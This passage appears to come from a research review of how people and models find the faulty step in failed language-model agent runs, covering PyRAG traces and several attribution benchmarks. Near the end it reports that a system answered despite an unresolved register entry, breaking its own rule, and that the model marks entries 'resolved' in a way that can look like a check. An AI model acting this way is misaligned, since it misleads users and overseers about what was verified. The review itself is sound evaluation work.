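Pseudo-code was 14 points better than plain prose for finding the faulty step, and interactive prose was 13 points better than plain prose. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from separating the steps and making the values easy to follow, which prose can also do. The differences in verdicts among the three interactive formats weren't statistically significant, nor were the differences in time between any two formats.

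The verdicts are a poor measure here, because a student who called every solution wrong would have scored 90%, more than the average in any format. The paper also gives exactly the same test statistic for verdicts, faulty steps and time. Three different measures are unlikely to produce the same number, so at least two of the three are probably copying mistakes.

The results may not carry over to PyRAG. A student can check a sum in a school problem without looking anything up, but a reader has to open the passages to tell whether a birth date in a PyRAG trace is wrong, and neither code nor a graph makes that check easier. The solutions with inserted errors in the study were also short, at four to seven steps.

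### Readers who don't know Python

Zhou and colleagues suggest that pseudo-code took extra effort for students who weren't used to code, but they don't compare students with and without programming experience. Only 57% of the students who used pseudo-code gave a neutral or positive rating to the step-by-step presentation, compared with 82% for interactive prose and 97% for the graph. But the pseudo-code interface was the only one that didn't reveal the steps one at a time, so this rating may have little to do with code.

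PyRAG's programs are real Python, with loops, dictionaries and text templates, and are probably harder to read than the study's pseudo-code. But users don't have to see the Python, because software can extract the data dependencies from a program and draw them as a graph, the format that scored highest in the study. Doing this reliably for a prose log would be harder, because someone would first have to decide which sentences depend on which.

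A graph would let a reader who doesn't know Python see that the search for "iTunes" isn't connected to "Front Row". The same reader would notice hundreds of searches for single letters in the Aaron Goodwin run, but would need to know some Python to understand why they happened.

### Models that look for the failing step

Developers can also give a log to a language model and ask where the run went wrong. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduces Who&When, a benchmark for this task built from the failures of 127 systems in which several language model agents work together. The paper defines the decisive error as the earliest step whose correction would turn the failure into a success.

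Three experts applied this definition by reading the logs. They spent 84 hours on 184 failures, or about 27 minutes of expert time on each, and marked between 15% and 30% of their own first labels as uncertain. As with PyRAG's missing passages, the log alone couldn't show whether a website lacked a fact or the agent had failed to retrieve it, so the experts had to visit the website.

The best automatic methods identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases but the right step in only 14.2%. *TRAIL* (2025) is a set of 148 agent traces in which people marked the errors, 841 in total according to *CatchBench* (2026). *TRAIL* reports that the best model at the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 11%.

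Some of the difficulty comes from inconsistent labels. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026) reports that TRAIL's annotators marked similar errors sometimes at the tool call and sometimes at the model's output. Some of their written justifications contradict the text they marked. A model that picks the step next to the labelled one may therefore have made a reasonable choice.

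Tracing the dependencies between steps seems to help locate the faulty one. *FALAT* (2026) describes a method that follows them backwards through a log. On Who&When's automatically designed systems, the method found the faulty step in 46.0% of cases, compared with 38.8% for Claude Sonnet 4 working alone. On the hand-designed systems, the figures were 29.1% and 18.9%. Part of this gain could come from other features of the method, but a PyRAG program makes its data dependencies explicit, so a similar method might work better on its traces.

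### Longer runs and inserted errors

Newer benchmarks have many more runs. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, had people mark the first mistake in real runs by software, computer-use and science agents. They then tested six large models on the resulting benchmark, Traverse. Duan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RecordRoute*, trained a much simpler program to rank the steps of a run by their wording. The table shows the most accurate method in each test:

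| Runs | Steps per run, on average | Errors | Method | Exact step found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When Pro | 6 | inserted | RecordRoute | 90.9% |
| Traverse, science | 10 | natural | GPT-5.5 | 63.2% |
| TraceElephant | 27 | natural | RecordRoute | 27.1% |
| Traverse, software | 28 | natural | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.8% |
| Traverse, computer use | 33 | natural | GPT-5.5 | 32.3% |

RecordRoute's two scores are far apart partly because of how researchers made the benchmarks. According to *ReCast* (2026), Who&When Pro's developers start with successful runs, insert an error into each, and keep only the runs that then fail. This makes the labels reliable, but an inserted error may stand out by its wording, which RecordRoute uses to find errors. The students in the maths study looked for inserted errors too, so their scores may also be higher than they would be on natural errors.

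Trace length also affects how hard it is to find the faulty step. A random guess would be right about one time in six on Who&When Pro but only about one time in 27 on TraceElephant. PyRAG's traces usually have fewer than ten steps, so finding the faulty one should be easier than in most of these tests. The science result is encouraging for short traces, although it comes from only 38 failed runs.

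The large models often picked a step close to the faulty one. On software runs, GPT-5.5 found the exact step 21.9% of the time and was within three steps 48.7% of the time. A three-step error is small in a run of 28 steps, but in the Jed Hoyer program it could mean blaming the search for Hoyer when the date comparison was at fault.

Rahman and colleagues also trained Scout, a 4-billion-parameter model that located the first mistake more accurately than the much larger models they compared it with. The low scores in the table therefore aren't the best that models can do, and models released since these tests may do better without special training.

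A high score can also be misleading. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports that always blaming the last step is right 96% of the time on one set of shopping tasks. These runs often fail because the agent leaves something out, and annotators place such errors at the end. A method tested on PyRAG's traces should have to beat a similarly simple rule, such as blaming the first step that returns "unknown".

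Some failures may not have a single faulty step. Rahman and colleagues found no clear turning point in about 43% of the failed runs. In PyRAG's run about the two private schools, the planner wrote an incomplete prompt and the answerer misread it. Correcting either fault would probably have given the right answer. Replaying a run with one value or prompt changed can test such explanations.

### Trust in a tidy record

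In 84.1% of the failed software and computer-use runs that Rahman and colleagues studied, the last step looked correct by itself. PyRAG's answer of 12,790 to the Kirton End question also looks normal, so a user who doesn't expect an error has little reason to read the earlier steps.

In their discussion of risks, Shi and colleagues warn that errors and biases in the corpus can reach the answer while the trace makes it look well supported, which could give it "unwarranted credibility". In that case the trace may contain no faulty step, because the search can return a relevant passage and the answerer can read it correctly even when the passage is wrong.

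The language model itself marks a register entry "resolved", without a separate check, though the status can also look like the result of one. In the published record of the *North Star* run, the last update leaves one of the two entries active, and the system answers anyway, which breaks its own rule. Checking the final answer wouldn't reveal this, because the answer matches the reference.

Zhou and colleagues argue that interactive formats help people rely on models appropriately. Their experiment is weak evidence for this, because the students were told to look for errors and each saw only one correct solution. It can't show whether a neat layout makes people more likely to accept a wrong answer when nobody has warned them.

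The missing comparison of PyRAG's traces with prose logs could measure how much readers trust the answers as well as how well they find errors. Researchers would show readers answers, half of them correct, without the reference answers. They would then count how often readers found the faulty step, accepted a wrong answer, or rejected a correct one. A program trace could help readers find errors when they look for them and still make them more likely to accept a wrong answer.
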